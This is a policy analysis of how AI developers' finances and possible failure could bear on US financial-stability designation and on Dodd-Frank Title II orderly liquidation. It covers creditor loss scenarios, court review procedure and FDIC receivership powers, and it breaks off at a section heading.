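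According to the report, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-center debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure covers large technology companies and utilities as well as data-center developers, special-purpose companies and private credit vehicles. Most of these borrowers would keep paying their debts if one AI developer failed.

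If 5 percent of the banks' exposure, or $50 billion, depended on the failed developer, and the banks recovered 60 percent of it, they would lose $20 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, the 22 largest banks took hypothetical losses of roughly $550 billion and stayed above their minimum capital requirements. The 5 percent is a guess, but even if the true share were several times higher, the losses would not threaten the banks.

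Guarantees would pass some of the lenders' losses to richer companies. According to 樊 (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary of the Federal Reserve's findings, chipmakers often guarantee a minimum value for the chips that lenders hold as collateral. If a developer fails and the chips sell for less, the chipmaker pays the difference. This works well for a single failure, but in an industry-wide slump the guarantees would all come due while the chipmaker's own sales were falling. The Federal Reserve concluded that these companies could lose much more in a downturn than their balance sheets show.

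They also differ in how much of it they can absorb. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) describes research on ten large technology companies. Data-center builders now invest nearly as much as their operations bring in, and so borrow more, while chipmakers still pay for expansion out of their own earnings.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a November speech that opaque financing can make selloffs worse because investors cannot tell where the risk is. This seems right, and the same opacity makes it hard for the Council to estimate which lenders would fail, since the lenders themselves may not have compiled the necessary data. A private credit fund knows which data centers it has lent against, but it may not know how much of each one's income comes from a single developer.

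### One creditor's loss

Broadcom is a good test case because its agreement with Anthropic sets a definite ceiling on how much Anthropic can borrow. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. If it borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing, it would owe about $50 billion after two years at the lower rate.

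The calculation below leaves out interest and assumes that Anthropic has used the whole facility, as a developer short of cash probably would. "Collateral" here means whatever Broadcom could earn from the returned chips and apply to the notes. The collateral values and recovery rates are assumptions. Broadcom's capital is its shareholders' equity, which was about $80 billion at the end of its 2025 fiscal year.

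| $ billion | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Collateral | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Unsecured claim | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| Recovery rate on that claim | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Recovery on that claim | 11 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| Loss | 11 | 22.4 | 37.8 |
| Loss as a share of capital | 14% | 28% | 47% |

Broadcom would survive all three cases on these numbers. Its equity is a generous measure of its ability to absorb losses, since much of what it owns is goodwill from acquisitions, but its free cash flow of about $27 billion in fiscal 2025 also exceeds the loss in the middle case. Broadcom also has no depositors who could demand their money back at the news.

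The recovery rate depends mostly on what the failed developer's business is still worth. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Kahn. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. So a bankrupt Anthropic could stop training new models and still make money from the old ones, even at half the price, until customers left for something better. Recovery would therefore probably be well above 10 percent if a buyer or a court acted within a few months, and much lower if the process took two years.

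A much smaller loss could do more harm at a lender that has borrowed heavily. A private credit fund might hold $10 billion of loans, half financed by its investors and half by a bank. If $2 billion of those loans were to data centers that rely on the failed developer, and the fund recovered 45 percent, it would lose $1.1 billion, or 22 percent of its capital.

The bank is still safe, because the fund has $8.9 billion of assets against a $5 billion debt. But the fund's debt has risen from 50 to 56 percent of its assets. If its agreement with the bank sets a limit of 55 percent, the fund has to sell about $230 million of loans to pay down its debt. It will probably sell whichever loans it can sell fastest, which may have nothing to do with AI, and it will make few new loans. One such fund does not matter much, so a designation would need evidence that many funds would be in this position at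 once.

### Falling shares and forced sales

An AI developer hardly fits the Council's asset liquidation channel. Its main financial assets are Treasury bills and similar securities, which trade in a very large market, and it would have sold most of them before it failed. Anthropic also owns few chips. The forced sales would instead come from lenders selling chips they had seized, funds like the one above, and investors who had bought AI shares with borrowed money.

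Official estimates of the damage from an AI slump cover the whole market. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Gita Gopinath, who had recently left the IMF's second most senior job, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash as deep as the one after 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut US growth by about two percentage points. Her unofficial estimate suggests that the damage depends heavily on the size of the fall.

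Central banks agree that prices could fall a long way if AI disappoints. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, and that circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers, makes real demand hard to judge. The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and other firms in September and October, and 20 of them named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from half in May. Their concerns included cyberattacks that use AI, so the result is weaker evidence about developers' debts than it first appears.

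To use any of this in a designation, the Council would have to attribute some of the slump to one company's distress. Usually, though, investors will lose faith in AI generally before the weakest developer runs out of money. In that case, most of the damage would have happened even if the developer had survived. The Council could answer that a large bankruptcy gives investors new information. If Anthropic failed, they would learn something about OpenAI's likely revenue, and lenders might refuse to finance either company.

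Lost wealth is also only partly relevant. A fall in share prices can cause a recession by leading households to spend less, but the Council must find harm that passes through the financial system. US shares lost nearly half their value after 2000, yet the recession was mild and there was no wave of bank failures. In 2008 the losses fell on institutions that had borrowed heavily against assets they could not easily sell, and credit became hard to get.

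The situation in 2026 has features of both crashes. Equity has funded much of the AI boom, and Anthropic has raised most of its money by selling shares or notes that will become shares. But the Federal Reserve estimates that debt linked to advanced computing made up about 31 percent of this year's investment-grade bond issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. More than $1.1 trillion of this debt is outstanding in public markets, in addition to private loans. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve also found hedge fund borrowing at its highest since its data began in 2013. Business development companies were already limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more than they put in. A fall in AI shares would therefore hit some lenders that were already short of cash.

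### How fast customers could switch

For the critical service channel, the Council would have to show that banks or markets could not work properly without the developer's models, and that nobody could replace them in time. Many customers' contracts let them leave immediately. In the simplest cases, a programmer only has to point the software at another company's model and adjust the instructions. Switching takes longer when a company has to repeat its tests and security reviews, or has built agents around one model's behavior.

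Customers have had to do this a few times, though never because a developer failed:

- **Windsurf, June 2025.** Anthropic gave this maker of coding tools less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. Windsurf stayed open by buying capacity elsewhere and promoting Google's Gemini, but it stopped offering Claude to free users. Its product already worked with several companies' models, so this is close to a best case.
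- **US agencies, February 2026.** President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed up to six months for the Defense Department and others like it. The deadline was political and does not measure how long a switch takes, but officials evidently did not think the military could do it in a week.
- **The mid-2026 shutdown.** Customers who lost two of Anthropic's models under the government's order could still use its others. The Council could learn a lot by asking banks what they did in the meantime.

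These cases suggest that a flexible software company needs days to switch developers and a large, security-conscious organization needs months. They are little help in predicting what would happen if all of a developer's customers moved at once. Rivals would need enough spare computing capacity to serve them. The failed developer's chips would be available, but Google or Amazon designed many of them, and a rival whose software runs on Nvidia chips could not use those immediately.

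A sudden shutdown is unlikely if serving customers remains highly profitable. Creditors would want the service to keep running, because an AI model with no customers is worth far less to a buyer. The service would most plausibly stop overnight if a cloud provider, in a payment dispute, cut off a bankrupt developer that could not pay for the coming month. A modest loan to the developer could prevent this.

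The ECB worries about companies and public authorities relying heavily on a few outside providers. Such reliance is a good reason for a bank to test a second model, but it does not yet show that losing one provider would stop payments or trading, which the Council would have to establish.

### Is an AI developer too big to fail?

People use "too big to fail" to mean either that a company's failure would do unacceptable damage or that the government would rescue it. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* is mostly about the second meaning but also covers much of the first. Writing soon after OpenAI's backstop remark, Leicht identifies three things that make the company look indispensable: the AI boom supports the stock market, OpenAI has made deals with companies and governments that now need it to survive, and AI is becoming an important input to the economy and to national power.

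Rivals could replace OpenAI's models, as the White House has said, but Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could easily survive OpenAI's collapse, because its deals would fall through and investors would lose confidence. This wider damage is the best case for designating a developer, and it could occur even if OpenAI owed no single bank a large sum. Lenders would reconsider financing every data center whose tenant was a young company that had never made much money. If many of them stopped lending in the same month, construction would stop too, and some borrowers that needed to refinance would fail.

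The economist Gary Smith argued in MarketWatch in November 2025 that OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt any company it owed money to. The Broadcom calculation supports a similar claim about Anthropic, whose main suppliers are among the richest companies in the world.

OpenAI is a harder case because it has relied more on suppliers that borrow. In 2025 it agreed to pay CoreWeave, a data-center company with large debts, up to $22.4 billion, and it signed a contract with Oracle reportedly worth $300 billion. Oracle is profitable and would probably survive losing that contract, although its debts would become much harder to carry. CoreWeave might not survive losing OpenAI during a general slump, when other AI companies would also want less computing.

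Even if Smith is right about every creditor, a developer's failure could do serious harm without bankrupting any of its suppliers if it frightened investors into withdrawing money from funds that hold AI debt. Reserve Primary's small loss on Lehman was enough to start a run on other funds. But the Council would have to identify the funds holding AI debt, and most private credit funds limit withdrawals, which slows a run.

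Leicht gives three reasons to doubt a rescue: AI developers employ few people, other companies could reuse their chips and staff, and voters dislike AI. Only the possibility of reuse reduces the damage from a failure. This point is strong because a half-empty data center can serve another customer, whereas a closed car factory is expensive to convert. It gets weaker with time, because chips age quickly. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, argues that private credit has lent against short-lived collateral and that Washington will end up with the risk. The claim about collateral is plausible, but the claim about Washington is a political prediction, and the White House has so far said the opposite.

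On the evidence of late 2026, Anthropic's failure by itself probably would not do the "severe damage" to the economy that the Council's proposed guidance requires. A collapse in AI investment that took down several developers might. The evidence for OpenAI is too thin to be confident either way. Five findings would do most to settle the matter for any developer:

1. **Concentrated lending.** How much have funds, insurers and banks lent against buildings and chips that this developer rents, and how much of their own capital would each lose? If a dozen large lenders would lose a quarter or more, the case for designation is much stronger.
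2. **Guarantees.** If Google or another rich company has promised to cover the developer's rent, most of the loss stops there.
3. **Chip prices in a slump.** A lender that can sell two-year-old chips for 60 percent of their cost is in a very different position from one that gets 20 percent.
4. **Contagion between developers.** When bad news affects only one developer, do lenders charge the others more? If they barely react, the argument that one failure would bring down the industry looks weak.
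5. **Switching time.** Banks could find this out by turning off their main model for a day in a planned exercise and seeing which work stops.

The Council has not published findings on any of these. The U.S. Treasury reported little about the March 2026 discussion of AI investment except that members "noted the resilience of the financial system". In July, according to the Treasury, the Council's quarterly monitor covered AI's implications for labor and capital markets, and staff described the work of the Council's AI Working Group and four roundtables with the private sector. Neither Treasury summary estimates losses or names a developer.

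Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had begun modeling AI scenarios that range from a growth boom to a disappointment. If the staff added a scenario in which one large developer stops paying its bills while the others keep operating, the Financial Stability Oversight Council would have a much better basis for deciding whether to begin a review.

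## Opening an orderly liquidation

The Council can designate a healthy company under Title I, but Title II applies only to a failing company. Before the FDIC can take one over, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's own board must recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary must agree. If the company's directors object, a judge in Washington has 24 hours to review the decision.

### Two votes and seven findings

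Officials call this the "three keys" process, according to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). Each board needs the votes of two thirds of the members then serving. With every seat filled, that means five of the seven Federal Reserve governors and four of the five FDIC directors. The Secretary can ask the boards to consider a recommendation but can't go ahead without one from each. The votes can be quick. In March 2023 the same agencies completed a similar procedure in a weekend to protect uninsured depositors at two failed banks.

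The written recommendation has to cover eight subjects, including why bankruptcy would not be appropriate. The Secretary then consults the President and must make all seven findings in section 203(b), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*:

1. The company is in default or in danger of default.
2. Its failure, and its resolution under ordinary law such as the Bankruptcy Code, would have "serious adverse effects on financial stability".
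3. No viable private sector alternative is available to prevent the default.
4. The effect on creditors, counterparties and shareholders is appropriate, given what the receivership would do for financial stability.
5. A receivership would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness at other companies.
6. A federal agency has ordered the company to convert all its convertible debt that is subject to such an order.
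7. The company meets Title II's definition of a financial company.

The FDIC takes the finding on convertible debt to mean contingent convertibles, which are bonds that turn into shares when the issuer gets into trouble. Anthropic has only ordinary convertible notes, which no federal agency can order it to convert. Read literally, section 203 would still require such an order. The sensible reading is that a company with no contingent convertibles meets the requirement automatically. The Secretary could probably rely on that reading, because the court that reviews the petition does not review this finding.

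Congress learns of a receivership only after the receiver is appointed. The Secretary must then send its leaders and two committees a summary within 24 hours, and the Government Accountability Office later reviews the decision. The summary must identify "the banks and financial companies" that might be able to provide the failed company's services. If that company were an AI developer, the Secretary would have none to name, because the developer's likely replacements are other technology companies.

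### What counts as default

A company is in default or in danger of default if it meets any one of four definitions:

- A bankruptcy case has begun, or is likely to begin promptly.
- The company has suffered, or is likely to suffer, losses that will use up all or nearly all its capital, and it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding this.
- Its assets are, or are likely to be, less than its obligations "to creditors and others".
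- It is, or is likely to be, unable to pay its obligations in the normal course of business, leaving aside any that it genuinely disputes.

The definition based on inability to pay obligations suits an AI developer best. Officials can use it before the developer misses a payment and support it with a cash forecast that outsiders can check. The definition excludes disputed obligations, so a developer that withheld rent because a data center opened late would not be in default for that reason alone.

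Comparing assets with obligations could give badly wrong results. Anthropic's spending commitments are nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments. If officials counted them in full and ignored the computing that Anthropic will get in return, they could declare it in default today, along with many healthy companies that have long leases. A fairer comparison would count only the amount by which each contract's cost exceeds the value of the computing. It would also include the value of the model weights, which competent valuers could easily disagree about by tens of billions of dollars.

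The definition based on capital has a similar weakness. Because spending on new models counts as an expense, a developer could use up its capital on paper while investors were still eager to buy its shares. But it would then have a reasonable prospect of raising more capital, so the definition would not apply.

### A judge with one day

Once the Secretary has made the findings, the FDIC becomes receiver without a court hearing if the company's directors consent. The U.S. Code's *Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection* (2011) protects directors from liability for consenting. If they refuse, the Secretary files a petition under seal in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., regardless of where the company is based.

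The company can oppose the petition at a closed hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the judge may consider only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is in or near default and that it is a financial company. Judge Collyer applied the same standard to MetLife's designation, but she could examine all the Council's reasoning and took more than 14 months to rule.

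Under Title II, a judge has 24 hours to rule on the Secretary's petition after receiving it. If the judge does not rule in that time, the petition is granted automatically and the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If the judge rules for the Secretary, the company has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the receivership during the appeal. The appeal judges may consider only the same two findings the judge reviewed.

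If the judge rules against the Secretary, she must give written reasons, and the Secretary can immediately correct and refile the petition. The Council had no such chance after it lost to MetLife.

Anyone who recklessly discloses the petition faces a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison, so creditors and employees learn of the case only once it is over. The directors would also struggle to arrange a last-minute rescue, because they couldn't tell an investor why they needed an answer by the next day.

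No Treasury Secretary has filed a petition to open an orderly liquidation, so nobody knows how a hearing would run. The federal district court in Washington has published rules for these petitions, but *Dodd-Frank Resolution Authority* (2011), a post on the bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, described the rules as skeletal and noted that half the text repeats the statute.

The FDIC would prefer to take over on a Friday after US markets close and use the weekend to set up a bridge company. If the directors were likely to object, the Secretary would have to file on Thursday evening. An AI developer's customers use its models all weekend, so the date of its next large computing bill would probably matter more than the day of the week.

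### A developer that cannot pay for its computing

Suppose the Council designated the hypothetical developer while it held mostly Treasury bills. By 1 March 2030, the developer has $12 billion left. Each month it spends $6 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else, and receives $4 billion from customers. It is short by $3 billion a month, so its money will run out at the end of June. A funding round has just failed.

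In March the developer might still find other investors, so a finding that it was "likely" to be unable to pay would be open to argument. By May it has $6 billion and no offers, and the finding would be easy to defend. By July the finding would be beyond dispute, but the receiver would take over a company with no cash. The FDIC describes the same tension for banks, where officials want to give a bank time to recover but also want to step in before its money is gone.

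**No private alternative.** A cloud company might want to buy the developer, but if competition authorities needed six months to approve the sale, it would come too late to prevent the default.

Harm to financial stability would be the hardest finding to support, because one developer's failure probably wouldn't do severe damage by itself. The Secretary would also have to show that Chapter 11 would not contain the harm. Lehman's derivatives counterparties could cancel their contracts at once, but an AI developer's computing suppliers and landlords generally can't cancel theirs just because it has filed for bankruptcy, as long as it pays for what it uses after filing.

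The developer would still need about $3 billion a month to keep buying computing power. Lenders normally make such loans to bankrupt companies because the court lets them be repaid ahead of older creditors, but in a slump they may refuse. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US and Canadian governments had to lend it about $33 billion because nobody else would. The strongest case for using Title II on an AI developer would be a slump in which several developers were failing and no private lender would finance a bankruptcy. The FDIC expects access to cash to be a key factor in choosing between bankruptcy and Title II for a large bank, and the same reasoning applies to an AI developer.

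**Financial company.** The earlier designation settles this. Without it, the case would end here, because the developer fails the revenue test.

If the directors objected, they would probably lose. The judge could check in a day whether a cash forecast showed the developer in danger of default, and the designation would settle whether it was a financial company. She could not review the finding on financial stability, the weakest part of the Secretary's case, or ask for the loss estimates that were missing in the MetLife case. Officials could therefore seize a developer on evidence that would not have been enough to designate it.

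The directors can get a public hearing only by filing for Chapter 11 before the Secretary acts. That might not work for long, because a bankruptcy filing meets one of the four definitions of default, and the FDIC can be appointed after the case has begun, although it would rather start before.

### A solvent developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a developer has cash and growing revenue like Anthropic's, and tests show that its newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer refuses to withdraw the model, and some officials want the FDIC to take control of the company.

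Regulators could not find that the developer is in default or in danger of default. It is not heading for bankruptcy, has plenty of capital, owns more than it owes, and pays its bills. Title II also concerns the harm to financial stability from a company's failure, and here the harm would come from the company staying in business. Designation would not change this, because it settles only whether the developer is a financial company.

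Determined officials might look for a way around this, and there are three to consider:

- **Future lawsuits.** If the model had already caused a disaster and victims had credible claims for $200 billion against a developer worth $150 billion, its obligations probably would exceed its assets. That would be a real default. A forecast that somebody might one day misuse the model would not be enough.
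- **A shutdown order.** The government could use another law to switch off the developer's models and wait for the money to run out. With cash and investments worth nearly twice its commitments for the next 12 months, the developer could probably hold out for more than a year. If the aim was obvious, a judge might also reject the default finding as a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason was contrived.
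- **The directors' consent.** If the directors agreed to a receivership, no judge would check whether the developer was really failing. The Secretary would still have to make the finding in writing, though, and it would be false.

An official whose concern is the model rather than the company's debts needs a different law.

### The challenge that came too early

Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, told a House committee in 2013 that the 24-hour procedure was probably unconstitutional in several ways. The government can seize property without a hearing in an emergency, but it must provide a full hearing promptly afterward. In *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, Merrill (2013) argued that Title II provides a hearing before the seizure but makes it so short that it is almost meaningless.

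He also thought courts would resent having to approve a decision while ignoring five of the seven findings behind it, and that this might violate Article III of the Constitution, which protects the independence of judges. The threat of prison for truthfully reporting a civil case seemed to him to conflict with the First Amendment. Merrill (2014), in *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority*, later called the procedures unprecedented.

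The company can appeal the decision, so Merrill went slightly too far when he told the committee that nobody could contest it afterwards. But the appeal covers only two findings, and creditors can't appeal at all. His due-process argument looks strongest for creditors, because they can lose billions of dollars in a case they are not allowed to know about.

By then a lawsuit was already under way. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2013) lists as plaintiffs State National Bank, a small bank in Big Spring, Texas, along with two advocacy groups and a group of states, eventually eleven. The states challenged only Title II. Their pension funds owned bonds issued by large financial companies, and the states argued that these bonds were worth less because the FDIC might treat some creditors worse than others. They said that Title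 II violated due process and the Constitution's requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws, and that Congress had given officials too much discretion.

The trial judge, Huvelle (2013), dismissed the whole case in *State Nat. Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* without deciding any of this. She found that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue and had sued too early. In July 2015 the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed with her about Title II in *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015). Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that the states would lose money only if the government liquidated a company whose bonds they held and then treated them worse than similar creditors. They had not shown that their bonds had already lost value. If merely owning a bond were enough to sue, almost any investor could challenge any change to bankruptcy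 law.

The court also rejected the bank's challenge to the Council. The bank had argued that designation made its competitor GE Capital look safer and so helped it borrow cheaply. Kavanaugh thought this too speculative, since designation had also subjected GE Capital to heavier regulation. An AI developer challenging a rival's designation would probably face the same problem.

The appeals court let the bank continue its claims against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank also created. The later rulings in Law360's *State National Bank of Big Spring et al v. Geithner et al* concern only that bureau. The challenge to Title II therefore ended in 2015 without a decision on whether the 24-hour procedure is constitutional.

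The government accepted that the states could raise their arguments again if a real liquidation harmed them. An AI developer facing a petition could argue at the hearing that the procedure was unconstitutional, without waiting for a liquidation, because it would be the company the government was trying to seize. But the judge would have only one day to decide that question before losing control of the case, unless she held that the deadline was invalid too.

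### Would a longer hearing cause a run?

The standard defense of the 24-hour limit is that a normal trial would destroy the company. If depositors and overnight lenders hear that the government thinks a bank is failing, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank took out $42 billion in one day. Merrill accepts this defense of speed and secrecy, and proposes returning to the House's version of Title II, under which officials would appoint the receiver first and anyone affected could then ask a court for a full review.

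An AI developer has no depositors, and Anthropic has little debt that lenders could call in overnight. But customers could still leave. Suppose the hypothetical developer faced a two-week public hearing, and a tenth of its remaining customers left at the start of each week. It would lose roughly $300 million of revenue during the hearing, and its monthly revenue afterwards would be about $760 million lower than before. That would seriously hurt a company already short of money, but the loss would be far smaller than $42 billion in a day, and a loan could cover it.

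Suppliers might demand payment in advance, and rivals would certainly try to recruit the developer's best engineers. Chapter 11 handles the suppliers reasonably well. A secret hearing would not help keep the engineers, who would be just as free to leave once the FDIC announced the receivership.

The government's better argument could be that the run would happen at the funds that had lent to the developer's landlords. Investors in those private credit funds might panic as Reserve Primary's did. But secrecy would delay the news by only a day or so, and the funds' limits on withdrawals would slow a run anyway. Investors would also have seen a listed developer's cash shrink over successive quarterly reports, so its troubles would not surprise them.

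The defense could be more convincing in two situations. If a developer had started to pay for its chips with loans that lenders could refuse to renew each morning, it could suffer a run much like Lehman's. And if officials had good grounds to believe that an employee would copy the model weights on hearing of a receivership, they would need a day or two of secrecy, though for security rather than financial reasons.

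Without something of that kind, the government would struggle to justify denying an AI developer at least several days in court, since the emergency would have been building for months. The due-process objection is therefore stronger for an AI developer than for the banks and brokers that Congress had in mind. Merrill's proposal would help creditors, who would finally get a hearing. It would help the developer less. Merrill concedes that a court would be reluctant to undo a receivership once it had begun, and by then many of the engineers might be working somewhere else.

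## Running and paying for the receivership

As receiver of an AI developer, the FDIC can hold suppliers to their contracts, drop those it does not want, and borrow from the Treasury to pay the bills. These powers are in several ways stronger than those of a company in chapter 11. But the FDIC's plan for using them suits a company with plenty of long-term debt and assets that hold their value for a year or so, and an AI developer may have neither. No official has used these powers. When large banks failed in March 2023, officials in the United States and Switzerland used bailouts instead.

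### Taking control of the company

Under the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of the Corporation*, the FDIC takes over every right and power of the company and its shareholders, officers and directors. It can run the business or sell it without a shareholder vote. If the company was already in bankruptcy, that case ends. The court's earlier orders stay valid under the U.S. Code, so a lender whose loan the court had approved would keep its protection.

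The FDIC must remove managers who are responsible for the company's condition, whereas in chapter 11 the existing managers normally stay in charge. The FDIC can replace a bank's managers with an experienced banker from outside. But at an AI developer, the founder who signed too many computing contracts may also be the person the researchers came to work for, so some of them may leave when the founder does. The FDIC could perhaps keep a chief scientist who had no say over spending and so did not cause the failure.

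The FDIC can also take back two years of pay from executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the company's failure, and can go back further in cases of fraud. Pay includes bonuses, severance and any profit from selling the company's shares. An FDIC rule presumes that the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chair were responsible unless they show otherwise. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a trustee can recover some payments to insiders, but generally has to show that the company was insolvent at the time or got too little in return.

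In serious cases, another section of the U.S. Code lets regulators ban an executive from working for any financial company for at least two years. The ban would restrict the former head of an AI developer less than a banker, because a rival AI developer is probably not a financial company and could hire them immediately.

### Moving the business into a bridge company

The FDIC sets up a bridge company by granting it a charter and appointing its directors. It then chooses which assets, contracts and debts to transfer to the bridge company, and leaves the rest in the failed company. It cannot transfer more debts than assets, so the bridge company starts out solvent, at least on paper. The bridge company can last for two years, and the FDIC can extend that by one year up to three times.

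For an AI developer, the FDIC would probably move the model weights, the staff, the customers and enough computing power to serve them. It would leave behind the shareholders, most of the debt and the leases on unfinished data centers.

| | Title II | Chapter 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a contract because the company has failed | Suppliers and customers generally cannot | Same for most contracts, but lenders can withdraw a promise to lend |
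| Moving a contract to a new company | Needs no consent | Needs consent for some contracts, including many software and patent licenses |
| Cancelling derivatives | Counterparties must wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day | Counterparties can cancel at once |
| Landlord's claim for future rent | None | One to three years' rent on a building |
| New money | Treasury credit line | Private lenders, with the judge's approval |
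| Creditors' say | They can sue if the FDIC rejects their claim | They vote on the plan, and a judge supervises throughout |

For the first 90 days of the receivership, a company that has a contract with the developer needs the FDIC's consent to cancel it for almost any reason. Without that consent, a cloud provider could not cut off the developer over an old unpaid bill. The FDIC would still have to pay for any computing it uses after taking over.

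A receiver could raise cash quickly by using its power to make banks honor an unused credit line like Anthropic's, as long as it repaid them as an expense of the receivership. But the banks could refuse if the developer had failed to meet some other condition in the agreement, and the developer may well have drawn the whole line already.

The FDIC can also repudiate, or cancel, contracts it finds burdensome. It then owes the other side only "actual direct compensatory damages", which exclude lost profits. On the assumptions used earlier, Amazon would lose about $31 billion if Anthropic dropped their contract. Most of that is income Amazon expected to earn, so the FDIC would argue that it owed very little. Amazon could claim the whole loss in bankruptcy, although it might collect only a small part.

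Every creditor is entitled to at least what it would have received in a chapter 7 liquidation, so Amazon would get some of the money back. If chapter 7 would have paid 10 cents on the dollar, Amazon could demand about $3.1 billion. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) notes that this comparison with chapter 7 is harder to make than the similar one in chapter 11, because Title II pays creditors in a different order from the Bankruptcy Code. For an AI developer, someone would also have to estimate what the weights would have sold for in a chapter 7 liquidation.

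The derivatives rule responds directly to Lehman's failure. The pause gives the FDIC roughly a weekend to move the contracts to the bridge company, after which the counterparties have no reason to cancel. An AI developer has few ordinary derivatives, but a federal appeals court held in 2012 that an electricity supply contract was a "forward contract", a type that a supplier can cancel when its customer goes bankrupt. A day's pause might therefore prevent a developer that buys power for its own data centers from losing its supply.

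### Who gets paid first

Lenders with collateral are entitled to its value. Title II ranks everyone else as follows:

1. The receiver's own expenses, including computing it uses after taking over
2. Money owed to the US government, including the Treasury credit line
3. Recent wages, up to a limit for each employee
4. Contributions to employee benefit plans
5. General creditors, such as bondholders, suppliers and landlords
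6. Creditors who agreed to rank below the others
7. Wages owed to senior executives and directors
8. Shareholders

Each group of creditors must be paid in full before the next one gets anything. Within a group, the FDIC can pay some creditors more than others if this keeps essential operations running or raises more money overall, provided that everyone gets at least what they would have received in a chapter 7 liquidation. For example, it might pay a chip supplier's old bills in full and give a landlord 20 cents on the dollar. Bankruptcy judges sometimes allow similar payments to vital suppliers, but creditors can object beforehand, while under Title II they mostly find out afterwards. The FDIC has 180 days to decide on a claim, and a creditor can sue only after the FDIC rejects the claim or misses that deadline.

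### The single point of entry plan

In 2013, the FDIC developed its main strategy for a large banking group, "single point of entry". Only the parent company goes into receivership. Its subsidiaries, which hold the deposits and deal with customers, stay open.

Suppose a parent company has raised $60 billion from shareholders and $50 billion from bondholders and put all $110 billion into its subsidiaries. The subsidiaries lose $70 billion, so they are now worth $40 billion. The FDIC moves them into a bridge company and leaves the shareholders' and bondholders' claims with the parent. The shareholders lose their entire $60 billion. The bondholders lose $10 billion and receive shares in the new company, worth $40 billion, in place of their bonds. Depositors and trading partners lose nothing, so they have less reason to run.

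The FDIC expects this to take nine months or longer. It depends on preparation that regulators require of the largest US banking groups. These groups must keep enough long-term debt at the parent company to absorb big losses, and keep most other business out of the parent so that its failure doesn't affect anyone essential.

No such rule applies to AI developers. A company that grew quickly from a start-up may have its staff, customers and computing contracts in the parent itself. The FDIC could not then leave the parent's creditors behind without also leaving behind the suppliers it needs. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion that Broadcom has agreed to accept in notes, that debt could absorb losses. But the FDIC would be imposing those losses on the company that provides Anthropic's chips, and might be offering that company shares in an AI developer as compensation.

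Reducing debt would also do little to close the developer's shortfall. If the hypothetical developer from earlier had $10 billion of bonds paying 9 percent interest, wiping them out would save $75 million of the $3 billion it is short each month. A failed bank can recover if its losses stop and somebody restores its capital, but an AI developer in this position has to spend less or earn more.

### Keeping something worth selling

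A developer could lose much of its value within weeks, because employees who expected to get rich from their shares might leave once the shares were worthless. The FDIC could offer retention bonuses. Paying 500 people $2 million each would cost $1 billion, which seems reasonable for keeping a business worth tens of billions. Title II is more flexible than chapter 11 here, since the Bankruptcy Code sharply limits retention bonuses for insiders. But even with a bonus, engineers would have no assurance that the developer would train another leading model.

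Title II requires the FDIC to liquidate the failed company, and the U.S. Code states that liquidation is the purpose of the procedure. The FDIC can satisfy this requirement by closing the old company while the business continues in the bridge company and then under new owners, so the models could keep running.

The more awkward provision, the U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, requires the FDIC to determine that its actions are necessary for financial stability and "not for the purpose of preserving" the company. Suppose the developer needs another $5 billion of computing and six months of work to finish its next model, and will lose customers to better models without it. In chapter 11, managers could put the plan to creditors, who might accept the risk because the money is largely theirs. The FDIC would be risking a government credit line. It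 could argue that a better model would raise the sale price and help repay the Treasury, but a cautious agency with no experience of training models would probably pause the work and look for a buyer.

The most likely buyers are Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and competition authorities would want to examine a sale to any of them. Title II shortens the first waiting period for merger review to 15 days, as bankruptcy law does, but the authorities can extend it.

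### How much the Treasury would lend

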